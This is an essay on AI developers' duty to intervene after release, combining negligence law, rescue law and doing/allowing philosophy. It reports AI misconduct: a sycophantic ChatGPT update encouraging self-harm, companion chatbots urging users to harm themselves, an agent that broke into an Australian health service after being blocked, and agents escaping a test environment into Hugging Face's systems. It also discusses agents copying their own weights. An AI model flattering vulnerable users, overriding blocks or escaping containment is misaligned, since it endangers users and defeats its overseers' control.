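# The duty of AI developers to intervene when released systems cause harm

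## The question, and what a developer can still do after release

An AI developer is an organisation that trains an AI model and releases it, whether as a service on its own servers, as part of another firm's product or as files that anyone can download. Some released systems give dangerous advice. People use others to plan crimes, and AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text) have started to do things that nobody asked them to do. The duty to intervene, if developers have one, is a duty to respond to such problems by warning people, telling the police, closing an account, or repairing or withdrawing the system. The question is new for AI, but similar questions came up long before it. Philosophers have long disputed whether failing to stop a harm one has set in motion is as bad as doing it, judges have ruled on people who left hazards behind, and carmakers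 recall faulty cars.

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, faced this question in 2025. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began to get odd emails from users who felt that the chatbot understood them better than any human being and was revealing cosmic secrets to them, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). In April the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to the previous one. The emails had started before the update, which suggests that undoing it did not fix the whole problem. By November the Times had found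 nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine had been hospitalised and three had died, according to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

There are two different complaints to make about this, and it's easy to slide from one to the other.

One complaint is that OpenAI released the model carelessly. The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that that spring's model was too eager to keep users talking, and managers overruled them when tests showed that users kept coming back (the Times reporting again, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*). The other complaint is about what OpenAI did after the emails. Even if the testing had been faultless and nobody could have foreseen the trouble, from some day in 2025 OpenAI would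 have known that a system it was still running was playing a part in people's breakdowns. Did it have to act on that day, and how much did it have to do?

Careless release and failure to intervene can each occur without the other. A developer can release a system carelessly but respond to harm within hours, or take every sensible precaution before release and then ignore reports of harm. The evidence also differs, since a claim about careless release depends on what a competent developer would have tested before launch, while a claim about failing to intervene depends on who knew what, when they knew it, and what they could have done about it.

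Much of the legal writing on AI is about release. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) works through three imaginary cases: a computer worm that escapes from a company's tests, a released model that hacks bank accounts when a user tells it to make money, and a criminal who builds a worm with a poorly guarded system. In each case, the company is at fault because it developed or released the model without enough care. None of them involves a company that learns of a problem after release and does not act on it, which is the case at issue here.

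### Three situations

Developers find out about harm in at least three kinds of situation, and an argument that works in one may fail in another.

1. A user misuses the system. The harm then runs through another person's decision, and the developer may hold a warning sign that nobody else has. OpenAI had suspended the ChatGPT account of the 18-year-old who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, but reportedly did not tell the police, as Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, describes (the shooting has since led to litigation).
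2. The system gives harmful output to an ordinary user. There is no criminal to share the blame, and the person at risk is often the customer. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that a user of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot companions, wrote to its help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told the user to jump off a bridge. The allegation appears in NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve*. If it is true, the company had notice of at least one such conversation in writing.
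3. An autonomous system acts outside anyone's control. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop such a system, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*.

The best-documented cases of agents out of control happened during testing, so they suggest what could go wrong after release more than they show what has. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public health spending was blocked and then broke into a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* OpenAI said this happened during internal training and evaluation. It told the Australian government in September by emailing a public mailbox, and later apologised for its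 handling of the matter, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Between July 11 and 13, other OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, the Hindustan Times reports.

"Out of control" can mean that nobody is controlling an agent or that nobody could. The Hugging Face agents were out of control only in the first sense. They ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time, so somebody could have unplugged the machines, as Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out. If an agent copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto computers it paid for elsewhere, its developer would have nothing to unplug. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) treats that kind of escape as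 still hypothetical, while break-ins and break-outs have already happened. For the agents that exist, then, a duty to intervene would mostly be a duty to notice quickly, stop the machine and tell those harmed, which was the slow part in Australia.

### What each form of release leaves in the developer's hands

Nobody can owe a duty to do the impossible, so a good deal hangs on how the developer released the system.

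A developer has the most options after release when the system is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's own servers. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal for handling such incidents, sorts these options by what they restrict. A developer can block particular users, cap how many requests they send, filter outputs or remove a capability, forbid certain uses, or take the model off the market. In the paper's worked example, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, and journalists discover that political operatives are using its agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then lifts the restriction months later, once it has dealt with the culprits. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could itself hurt people, but this is a weaker reason not to intervene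 when the developer can restrict the model without shutting it down.

A developer that can see a danger may also fail to act on it. Lior describes a lawsuit in which a Florida father alleges that Google flagged his son's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, without restricting it, before the son took his own life. But a flag can be wrong, and a filter applied to hundreds of millions of people will make many mistakes. It is unsettled how many flags amount to knowledge of a danger. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, still lists more basic questions as open, such as how often to monitor a deployed system and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

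Once the model is built into another firm's product, the developer may see the requests the product sends without knowing who is typing them. It can cut off the firm's access, but that affects all of the firm's customers at once. The firm or the retailer is usually better placed to reach the people at risk, and a retailer can stop selling a product without any access to the model. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) reports that Amazon pulled AI toys for young children from sale after tests found disturbing content and dangerous advice.

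The developer loses more still if the customer runs the model on closed systems of its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology it can neither see what happens nor shut anything down, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). (Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had every reason to stress how little control it kept. But the claim is a plausible one for classified networks.)

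| Form of release | What the developer can know | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted system | Accounts, conversations, the system's actions | Warn users or police, ban accounts, limit features, update, roll back, withdraw |
| Inside another firm's product, model on the developer's servers | The product's traffic, seldom the person using it | Filter or update the model, alert the firm, cut off its access |
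| Inside another firm's product, model on that firm's computers | Whatever the firm chooses to report | Send warnings and updates, enforce the contract |
| Open weights | Public copies and altered versions, outside reports | Publish warnings and fixes, stop its own downloads, ask hosting sites to remove copies |

Intervening after release is hardest with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's reversal of its GPT-4o update with its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could withdraw the update, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing existing copies of gpt-oss-120b, although ending downloads from the main sites would make the model harder to get.

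*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, after release, developers watch the altered versions people post publicly, look for patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems, and share early warnings with other firms. It also describes fingerprints that help trace a variant to its source, though a determined user can defeat them. A corrected version helps only where people choose to install it. The framework, several of whose contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open weights itself, does not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies such a model to do harm.

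If it was unreasonable for a developer to give up the power of recall, it was at fault on the day it published the weights. The objection that a developer shouldn't escape a duty by throwing away the means to fulfil it has some force, but it applies to the decision to release. After release, the developer's duties can only come from the last row of the table.

### Negligence, omissions and the rule on rescue

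In common-law countries, among them England, the United States and most of Canada, an injured person who sues over carelessness usually sues in negligence, and has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done in its position.
- Causation: the breach brought about the harm, and no later event broke the connection.
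- Damage: the claimant suffered a kind of loss that the courts compensate, typically injury or damage to property.

Each element changes a little when the complaint is that a developer failed to step in. Breach depends on what the developer knew by a given date. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the chatbot contributed to a death, which is already hard. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but adds that such links don't establish the cause of any of them. The claimant must also show that the missing step would have made a difference, and a banned user may open another account or go to a competitor.

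When someone misuses a released system, the developer may argue that the misuse was an intervening act, a later choice by somebody else that can end the first person's responsibility. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to let a third party's misuse cut off liability when the defendant could not have foreseen it. Knowledge gained after release should weaken that defence, since a company whose staff have read a user's violent messages will struggle to argue that violence was unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded manufacturers, such as gun makers, from liability even for misuse they could foresee.

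The largest obstacle is establishing a duty. People and companies owe a general duty of care to those whom their activities foreseeably endanger, but that duty governs acts, and the common law generally imposes no duty to help others. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning in a shallow pond and walks on has generally broken no legal duty, however easy the rescue would have been. Defenders of the rule say that people should be free to mind their own business, and that a court could not decide which of twenty bystanders to blame or how much effort to expect of each. The rule has exceptions. A parent must help a child, someone who begins a rescue must not carry it out carelessly, and in many places a person whose own conduct created a continuing risk must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if that conduct was blameless.

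Omissions are harder to identify when the defendant runs software. A hosted chatbot produces every answer on the developer's machines. If the developer knows that the chatbot is telling a user to starve and leaves it running, its conduct can be described either as failing to intervene or as continuing to supply the advice. Under the second description, the case falls under the ordinary duty of care, and the rescue rule does not arise. With open weights, the developer's last act may have been uploading the model a year ago, and anything it fails to do afterwards is plainly an omission. So the developers most able to stop a harm are generally those whose inaction can most easily be described as action. An exception is a company that has already banned a threatening user. It no longer supplies that user with anything, so a failure to alert the police is an omission on any description.

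France and Germany, by contrast, can punish people for failing to help in an emergency even if they did not cause it. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code makes it a crime to deliberately withhold help from a person in danger when one could give it, or call for it, without risk to oneself or others. The maximum penalty in the ordinary case is five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. The same article punishes people who could safely prevent certain serious crimes by acting at once and choose not to. Under Section 323c of the German Criminal Code, failing to give necessary help in an accident or emergency, when it is reasonable to expect it, carries up to a year in prison or a fine. But legislators wrote both laws with people close to an emergency in mind, and it's far from obvious that a company holding a flagged conversation among millions is in that position.

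A duty to intervene that begins when a company learns of harm also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. Lior warns that developers might monitor less to stay ignorant. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers, but expects the threat of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. A workable duty to intervene probably also needs some duty to monitor for harm.

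Several kinds of evidence bear on whether developers have such a duty, and one kind can't substitute for another. Philosophical arguments test a principle by finding cases where it gives an answer that hardly anyone can accept, but they can't be used to predict what a judge will do. Precedents show what courts have accepted, though so far most of the defendants were not software companies. Experiments show how people judge, which matters a great deal to anyone facing a jury but doesn't establish that the judgement is correct. Incident records show what is feasible. Since OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update, no developer of a hosted chatbot can plausibly claim that a rollback is impossible.

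## Philosophical arguments about failing to stop a harm one has started

Under the common law, a passer-by may leave a stranger to drown in a pond. The philosopher Peter Singer famously used a similar scene to argue that morality requires a rescue. In a 1972 essay, which the charity Giving What We Can reproduces in *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, he imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He argues that he ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes is trivial compared with the child's death.

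Singer offers a stronger and a weaker version of the principle behind his drowning child example. Under the stronger version, anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The weaker version applies only to very bad things that can be prevented without sacrificing anything morally significant. Under both versions, the duty doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help. A passerby still has to rescue the child if other onlookers are ignoring it, although Singer accepts that a person's duty may shrink once others have actually helped.

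Even the weaker principle would require a lot from AI developers. A company that could stop its chatbot from encouraging a suicidal user by changing a setting would have to change it, and it couldn't excuse itself by saying that the user's family might have stepped in. But the duty would be no stronger because the company had built the chatbot. If the company could protect the users of a competitor's chatbot just as easily, it would owe them as much. That's hard to believe, because a firm seems to have more to answer for when the danger comes from its own product.

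Philosophers who reject Singer's principle usually accept some duty to rescue. One of them is Fiona Woollard, whose book defends the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, reports that she would require a person in an emergency to make a large sacrifice for a stranger, perhaps even to break an arm. She would also require people to contribute regularly, but more modestly, to continuing needs such as poverty. The large sacrifice is tolerable because such emergencies are rare in anyone's life, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has some in crisis at any given hour. Its position is closer to that of a donor facing endless need, so a view like Woollard's might require less of it in each case than of the passer-by at the pond. If developers owe their users more than that, it must be because they helped create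 the danger.

### Starting a harmful sequence and failing to stop one

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, other things being equal. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, illustrates it with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a trapped man, Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would not reach the hospital. In another version, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob pushes it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on in the first version but may not push the boulder in the second, although Bob survives and Victor dies in both.

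The doctrine is about which reasons can justify doing or allowing harm, not how bad it is to do either without justification. Warren Quinn, one of its defenders, held that letting someone die for no good reason may be just as bad as killing without one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. The doctrine therefore does little to excuse a developer that ignores a known danger out of laziness. It does more for a developer with a serious reason for holding back, such as its users' privacy, because that reason might justify allowing a harm even though it could never justify doing one.

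Philippa Foot, who started much of the modern debate about doing and allowing harm, distinguished the two by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in the harm. On her account, a person does harm by initiating the sequence or by sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped. A person allows harm by failing to stop a sequence already under way, or by enabling it through removing an obstacle, though other philosophers dispute that enabling belongs in this category. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, finds this account promising but incomplete, since Foot doesn't explain how sustaining differs from enabling or what sustaining and initiating have in common.

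Woollard argues in the 2013 paper that people do harm when a fact about their behaviour is part of the harmful sequence, and merely allow it when every relevant fact about their behaviour is a background condition. Facts about what happened, such as Bob's push, are suited to be part of the sequence, while facts about what didn't happen, such as the absence of Bob's car from the boulder's path, are normally only background conditions.

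Woollard, developing an idea of Quinn's, argues that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally because if morality ignored it, nothing would really belong to a person, even her own body. Her body would hardly be hers if others could injure her whenever this did more good than harm, or if she had to let anyone who needed it more use it. People therefore need protection against others' harmful acts and, within limits, permission to let harm happen. The argument for this permission is weaker for a company, which has property but no body or life of its own to protect.

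A developer that keeps a dangerous chatbot running may not be covered by the permission to allow harm, because in Foot's terms it is arguably sustaining the harm with every new answer. It is no defence that the user could have got the same answers from a rival. In one of Woollard's 2008 cases, an assassin who shoots a man has killed him, even though a second assassin's bullet would have killed him at exactly the same moment.

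Failing to act can occasionally count as doing harm. In Foot's example, an actor who doesn't turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to go wrong. Blair reports that Woollard explains this by what people take for granted. Audiences assume that the actors will be there, so an actor's absence stands out as a change in the world. By the same reasoning, once customers take it for granted that developers repair known dangers, a failure to repair one might count as doing harm. Blair's counterexample is a war in which bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air have become routine. Because the lack of oxygen no longer surprises anybody, Woollard's account implies that someone who sets off such a bomb merely allows people to suffocate. Similarly, an AI industry that ignored every report of harm could turn its neglect into mere allowing by getting people used to it. It would be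 better to consider expectations when deciding what developers owe than to let them determine whether a developer did the harm.

### The poisoned teapot

Some harms are delayed, so the person who started one may still be able to stop it. In 2013 the philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that such cases are a problem for anyone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing, and Jason Hanna developed the problem soon afterwards. *Letting Climate Change* (Unruh 2021) describes Hanna's main example, Poisoner. In the morning Agent puts a lethal dose of poison into a teapot from which Victim drinks every afternoon. It is now almost teatime, and Victim will die unless Agent gives a warning.

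Suppose a woman who poisoned someone this morning keeps quiet this afternoon. She is failing to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, though she isn't poisoning anyone now. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. Hanna assesses how bad it is by comparing it with other things she might do.

Suppose that two strangers (five in some versions) are drowning nearby, and Agent has time either to save them or to warn Victim. Intuitively, she ought to warn Victim. But if keeping quiet were an ordinary case of allowing harm, she should save the strangers, because fewer people would die. It seems to matter that she created the threat to Victim.

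Now suppose that no strangers are drowning but two people (five in some versions) are about to drink the tea. Agent can warn them only by driving over an innocent person who is trapped on the narrow road to them. Intuitively, she must not do this. But if keeping quiet were an ordinary case of doing harm, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing several, and it would be better to kill one. Foot used this reasoning to explain why the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five people and into one. So it also seems to matter that Agent would be running someone over now, whereas she has already put the poison in the pot.

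Persson named both of these intuitions. The "self-other divide" is the idea that people should be more concerned about harm that comes from their own agency than about harm that comes from elsewhere, and it sends Agent to Victim instead of the pond. The "present-self focus" gives priority to what a person does now over the results of what she did earlier, and it keeps her from driving over the person on the road. Anyone who wants to keep both has to say that letting oneself do harm is harder to justify than merely allowing harm but easier to justify than doing it. (Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, can escape the puzzle by counting lives. But they then have to tell Agent to leave Victim to the tea and, in the other case, to drive over the person on the road.)

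Philosophers discussed the present-self focus before it had a name. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagines a tired surgeon who carelessly gives five patients a chemical that destroys their organs. Without transplants they will die, and he will have killed them. A healthy young man with suitable organs has come in for a check-up. The surgeon may not cut the young man up, even though the surgeon would then have killed one person instead of five. Thomson thinks this remains true if the surgeon poisoned the five on purpose, hoping to inherit their money, and has since repented.

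Both verdicts are plausible for developers as well. If a developer has one team of engineers who could either repair a lethal fault in its own system or do somewhat more good on a project for strangers, it should repair the fault. But the cases involve only two or five strangers, and leave open what Agent should do if five hundred were drowning. The duty to one's own victims takes priority over causes that would do somewhat more good, but not necessarily over those that would do far more.

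A developer may not inflict serious new harm on third parties to stop a harm it started. For example, it may not wreck a hospital's computers to delete a dangerous copy of its model. Smaller intrusions are harder to judge. Thomson accepts, a little reluctantly, that a bystander may cross someone's land without permission to reach a switch that will turn a trolley away from five people, because the landowner's right against trespass is minor. Reading a flagged conversation seems closer to trespass than to serious harm, although some users would disagree about how minor their right to privacy is.

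### Why one's own past should matter

The simplest explanation of Agent's duty treats the poisoning as one long act that includes both putting in the poison and failing to warn Victim, because Agent will have killed somebody if Victim dies. This explains why Agent must save Victim before the drowning strangers, but not why she must spare the person on the road, since on this view she would be doing harm whether she harmed that person or let Victim die.

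Philosophers who favour this account therefore need a separate reason for giving more weight to present acts. Thomson's reason is that a person can choose only among the options in front of her. The surgeon can kill the young man or let the five patients die, in which case he will have killed them, but he can't choose never to have given them the chemical. If saving five lives isn't a good enough reason to kill the young man, improving the surgeon's moral record can't be one either. In *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, Johnson (2019) defends limits on harming that are relative to both the agent and the moment of acting.

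This reasoning has trouble when both of the harmful acts are in the past, as in Hanna's case Two Buttons. Last week Agent started something that is about to kill five people. Five minutes ago she pressed Button 1, which will save the five but kill someone else. She can now press Button 2, which would cancel the effects of Button 1, so the one person would live and the five would die.

On the present-self focus, Agent was wrong to press Button 1, for the same reason that she may not drive over the person on the road. Hanna argues that a defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing should then tell her to press Button 2, because it would be odd to forbid her to start a deadly process but permit her to leave it running when she could easily stop it. Unruh thinks there is also a case for not pressing Button 2, since the five are no longer in danger and pressing it would endanger them again.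 Counting lives doesn't settle the disagreement, because neither argument depends on how many people are at risk. The doctrine doesn't settle it either, since Agent lets herself do harm whether or not she presses the button.

Software updates can raise a roughly similar problem. A developer might find that its chatbot encourages delusions and release an update that makes it much more guarded. The update might make most users safer but discourage a few from seeking urgent medical help. Undoing it would protect those few but expose everyone else to the original fault. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 was easier to justify because problems discovered after the update suggested that the new version was more dangerous. When both versions are dangerous, a developer would do better to compare the risks than to ask which harm it would be doing and which it would be allowing.

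Hanna suggests that people's intuitions about these cases depend on how close to the present each harmful act is. Unruh thinks they depend on the order of the acts, and tests this by moving the whole story into the future. Agent knows that she will start the threat to the five and later press Button 1, but she can disable Button 1 now. If closeness to the present were what mattered, she should give priority to stopping the threat to the five, which she will start sooner, and so leave Button 1 working. Yet it seems permissible to disable it. Unruh concludes that people object to starting a new threat instead of leaving an earlier one to run, and it's unclear how the special importance of the present could explain that.

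On Unruh's preferred account, Agent's silence allows harm but is harder to justify than most cases of allowing harm. A stranger who knew about the poison and kept quiet would also allow Victim to die, but Agent's choice to keep quiet also determines whether her own earlier act becomes a killing. Unruh suggests that people could hardly think of themselves as individuals who deliberate and act if they took no special responsibility for their own actions.

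Unruh reports a reason based on self-ownership that Woollard offered in a review of Persson's book. A duty to help strangers is an imposition because it requires people to use their bodies and belongings to deal with somebody else's trouble. The duty intrudes less on people who are themselves part of the threat. This reason applies quite well to developers, because a company that has to pay for repairs to its own dangerous system can't easily complain that it is being made to deal with somebody else's trouble.

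Persson accuses people who accept the self-other divide of "repulsive moral self-indulgence" and asks why anyone should care more about her own violations of people's rights than about equally serious violations by others. If Agent walks past two drowning strangers so that she won't have killed anyone, she does seem to treat their lives as less important than her own innocence.

Unruh makes the charge harder to answer with a case called Potential Poisoner, in which Agent isn't sure whether the white powder she put in the tea was arsenic or sugar. She can either pour the tea away or save five strangers who she knows have swallowed arsenic. Unruh's intuition is that Agent may pour the tea away, and perhaps must, whether she is 95, 85 or only 75 per cent certain that she poisoned it. If one person drinks from the pot, at 75 per cent she would be giving up five lives to save, on average, three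 quarters of one. It is much less obvious that she should do this than that she should warn Victim in the original case.

Developers are usually in the position of the potential poisoner, but with far less certainty that harm will follow. Most of the people behind flagged conversations will never hurt anybody. Unruh's percentages don't show that a developer should prioritize preventing a faint chance of harm from its own system over preventing a near-certain harm elsewhere. A company might also favor that priority for selfish reasons, since it loses customers when harms are linked to its name. If it spent its whole safety budget on those harms and neglected worse dangers that it could cheaply reduce, Persson's complaint would be fair.

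Hanna considers and rejects a better defence of the priority. People who wrong others generally have a special obligation to them to prevent the damage, reduce it or make up for it. Agent has already wronged Victim by poisoning the pot, because this put Victim's life at risk. Her obligation to Victim can therefore give Victim priority over the drowning strangers. But owing something to one person doesn't entitle anybody to kill another, so Agent still may not drive over the person on the road. The argument thus supports both of the verdicts that seemed to conflict.

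Hanna objects that a duty to repair past wrongs doesn't cover harms that people haven't started yet. He imagines someone with a condition that will make her violent in her sleep unless she takes expensive drugs. The same money would prevent much more harm if she gave it to charity. It still seems that she should buy the drugs, but she can't owe this to her potential victims as repair for a past wrong, because she hasn't wronged anyone.

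Unruh responds with the example of a person prone to drunk driving, who ought to book a cab before he goes out, even if the fare is more than it would take to save a life through a good charity. Unruh argues that people have special obligations to those they can foresee wronging as well as to those they have already wronged. If it sounds strange for the driver to owe something to someone he has not yet wronged, he at least has a reason to avoid getting into a position where he would owe it.

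The best reply to Persson seems to be that Victim has a complaint against Agent that the drowning strangers don't have, and that Agent can go back to the teapot because of that complaint, without thinking about her own record. This reply also suits companies because, although they have no conscience to keep clear, they have put users at risk.

Unruh rejects the idea that letting oneself do harm belongs in a third category, neither doing nor allowing, which she nicknames "dallowing". She argues that we would still have to show how much harder dallowing is to justify than allowing, and why.

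### Giving up the power to stop a harm

In the cases so far, Agent can still intervene. Unruh's Third Button case is about whether she may give up that power in advance. Agent foresees that she will end up in Two Buttons and doesn't know what she ought to do there. She can now press Button 3, which disables Button 2, so she won't be able to undo Button 1 after pressing it.

Whether she may disable Button 2 now depends on whether she ought to press it later. If she ought to press it, she shouldn't disable it. If pressing it would be wrong, she may disable it, because doing so removes only a wrong option. Unruh argues that the doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't support either answer.

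Unruh applies the case to climate policy, so applying it to open weights is an extrapolation. But publishing weights obviously resembles pressing Button 3, because the developer gives up its power to withdraw the model. Suppose the poisoner throws away her phone at noon, when it is her only means of warning Victim. By teatime she can't give a warning, and she has no duty to do the impossible. But she still acted wrongly at noon, because she made it impossible to give a warning that she was going to owe.

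A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, so its duty applies when it decides whether to release them. It must then consider how likely it is that the model should later be withdrawn, and how bad it would be if nobody could do so. The inability to withdraw the weights is a strong reason against publishing a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, but it may hardly matter for a weak model.

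Third Button also gives a reason for developers to give up the power to withdraw a model. A developer might later withdraw a useful model for bad reasons, perhaps because a newer one makes more money or because a government wants it gone. People who hold copies of the weights are safe from that. If most of the withdrawals a developer could foresee would be wrong, giving up that power could count in favour of release.

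Button 3 is an imperfect analogy for publishing weights because it threatens nobody by itself, whereas publishing weights can create a danger and remove the means of recall in a single step. A developer can separate these steps by first offering the model as a hosted service, watching how people use it, and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring. This is the same kind of precaution as the drinker's cab. A developer that can no longer recall a model can still warn people about it, and it still has a duty to do so, which is all that Agent had to do for Victim.

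### Whether a company stays the same agent, and whether it needs to be at fault

The Poisoner case involves one person acting on a single day, but the people at an AI company who decided to release a system may have left before it harms anyone. Their successors could object that, unlike the poisoner, they did not create the danger.

Unruh thinks that governments, companies and other institutions can let themselves do harm if they meet two conditions. Their behaviour must be able to affect the outcome, and they must persist over time, so that the body that fails to act is identifiably the one that acted before. A city council that bought cheap, faulty switches for its railway meets both conditions if it later declines to replace them. A pressure group that could have persuaded the council to replace them but didn't try merely allows the harm, provided it had no part in the original purchase.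 Unruh doesn't claim to have settled which groups qualify.

An ordinary developer remains the same agent when staff leave, since it keeps its name, contracts and profits. It would be odd for it to keep the income from a system while disowning the dangers. A website that hosts other people's models is closer to a third party, at least until it does something to spread a particular model. Loose groups of volunteers who build a model together are harder to classify, because there may be nobody left who can act for them. When a company buys a developer, it's unclear whether the buyer is the same agent or a newcomer to a harm someone else started. But a buyer that keeps the system running can't avoid the duty by claiming to be a newcomer, because it is then sustaining any harm itself.

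The remaining difficulty is that the developer may not be at fault. It may have tested its system as carefully as anyone could and still find that the system is hurting people. The argument from special obligations depended on Agent having wronged Victim. If the developer has wronged nobody, it's not obvious that it owes more than a bystander does.

Unruh responds with a version of Poisoner in which Agent is not at fault. She spoons arsenic into the tea because one of the victims has labelled the jar as sugar. When she finds out, it still seems that she should save the tea drinkers before strangers. Unruh compares her to the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every precaution. The driver isn't to blame, but he isn't in a bystander's position either, and people expect him to take some responsibility for what he has done. Unruh suggests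 that a blameless poisoner should likewise take responsibility and so acquire special obligations to the people in danger.

The intuition is convincing, but the two halves of Unruh's defence are now in tension. The best answer to Persson was that Agent owes something to a person she has wronged. Without fault, it isn't clear that she has wronged anybody, so Unruh has to rely on the special importance of Agent's own actions, the idea Persson found self-indulgent. One solution is to base the obligation on the risk instead of the wrong. A developer that releases a system for its own purposes exposes other people to danger. The release can be reasonable and still leave the developer with a duty to look after those people if the system harms them. The developer would then owe them a prompt response even if it had no reason to apologise for the release.

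That proposal needs a limit, because almost everything people do affects somebody's safety. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that any ordinary act may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a strict rule against doing harm would leave people afraid to do anything. Unruh's reply in 2023, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, depends on whether the act increased anyone's risk beforehand. The same test would sensibly limit the duty to intervene. A developer would owe special care to people whose risk its system has raised, but not to someone hit by a bus on the way to buy a computer. The developer's knowledge would also matter, since Agent has to go back for the tea only once she learns what was in the jar.

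Misuse raises a further problem because, as Woollard notes, people don't usually count someone as having done harm if the sequence leading to it ran wholly through another person's independent will. When a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer can say that it only supplied a tool and that the criminal did the harm.

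## Philosophical arguments about harms completed by another person or a machine

A developer that blames the criminal for harm done with its system is relying on an old idea about causes. In a 1959 book, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a person who creates a situation is normally not responsible for what happens when someone else freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits it. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is normally not responsible if the buyer stabs someone with it. Whether this argument helps AI developers depends partly on whether a person or a machine completes the harm, since a machine isn't a criminal, and partly on whether someone can have a duty to stop a harm they didn't cause.

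### Weather, animals, people and machines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the law* (Honoré 2001) describes someone who wrongly blocks a footpath. A walker has to take a more dangerous route along a canal, falls in and hurts herself. The person who blocked the path caused the injury, because the detour made that kind of accident a good deal more likely. But someone who wrongly delays an airline passenger hasn't caused her death if her later flight crashes, because the delay didn't make a crash more likely.

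The walker might also end up in the water because of a gust of wind, a dog, a malicious passer-by or a delivery robot.

An ordinary gust of wind doesn't change who is responsible, since wind is one of the dangers of a canal path. The encyclopedia's later entry, also titled *Causation in the Law*, reports that courts in the English-speaking world make exceptions for coincidences and abnormally large natural events, but not for a weakness the victim already had. An attacker is responsible for the whole injury even if the victim turns out to have an unusually thin skull. By the same reasoning, a developer whose chatbot worsened a user's delusions couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the user was already prone to them.

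Animals are not blamed for the harm they do, so the law holds their keepers responsible. Honoré explains that keepers of dangerous animals are liable because they bear the risk of harm, whether or not they caused it themselves.

But if the passer-by deliberately throws the walker into the canal, most people would say that he injured her and that the person who blocked the path didn't, even though she was there only because the path was blocked.

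An AI system that completes a harm resembles a dog more than a human passer-by. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that an AI system is legally property, with no rights or duties, so nobody can sue it. It can't bear responsibility, so it can't take any away from anyone else. But a developer has less of an excuse than a dog owner, who didn't design the dog, because the developer chooses what its model learns to aim at and can often correct it later.

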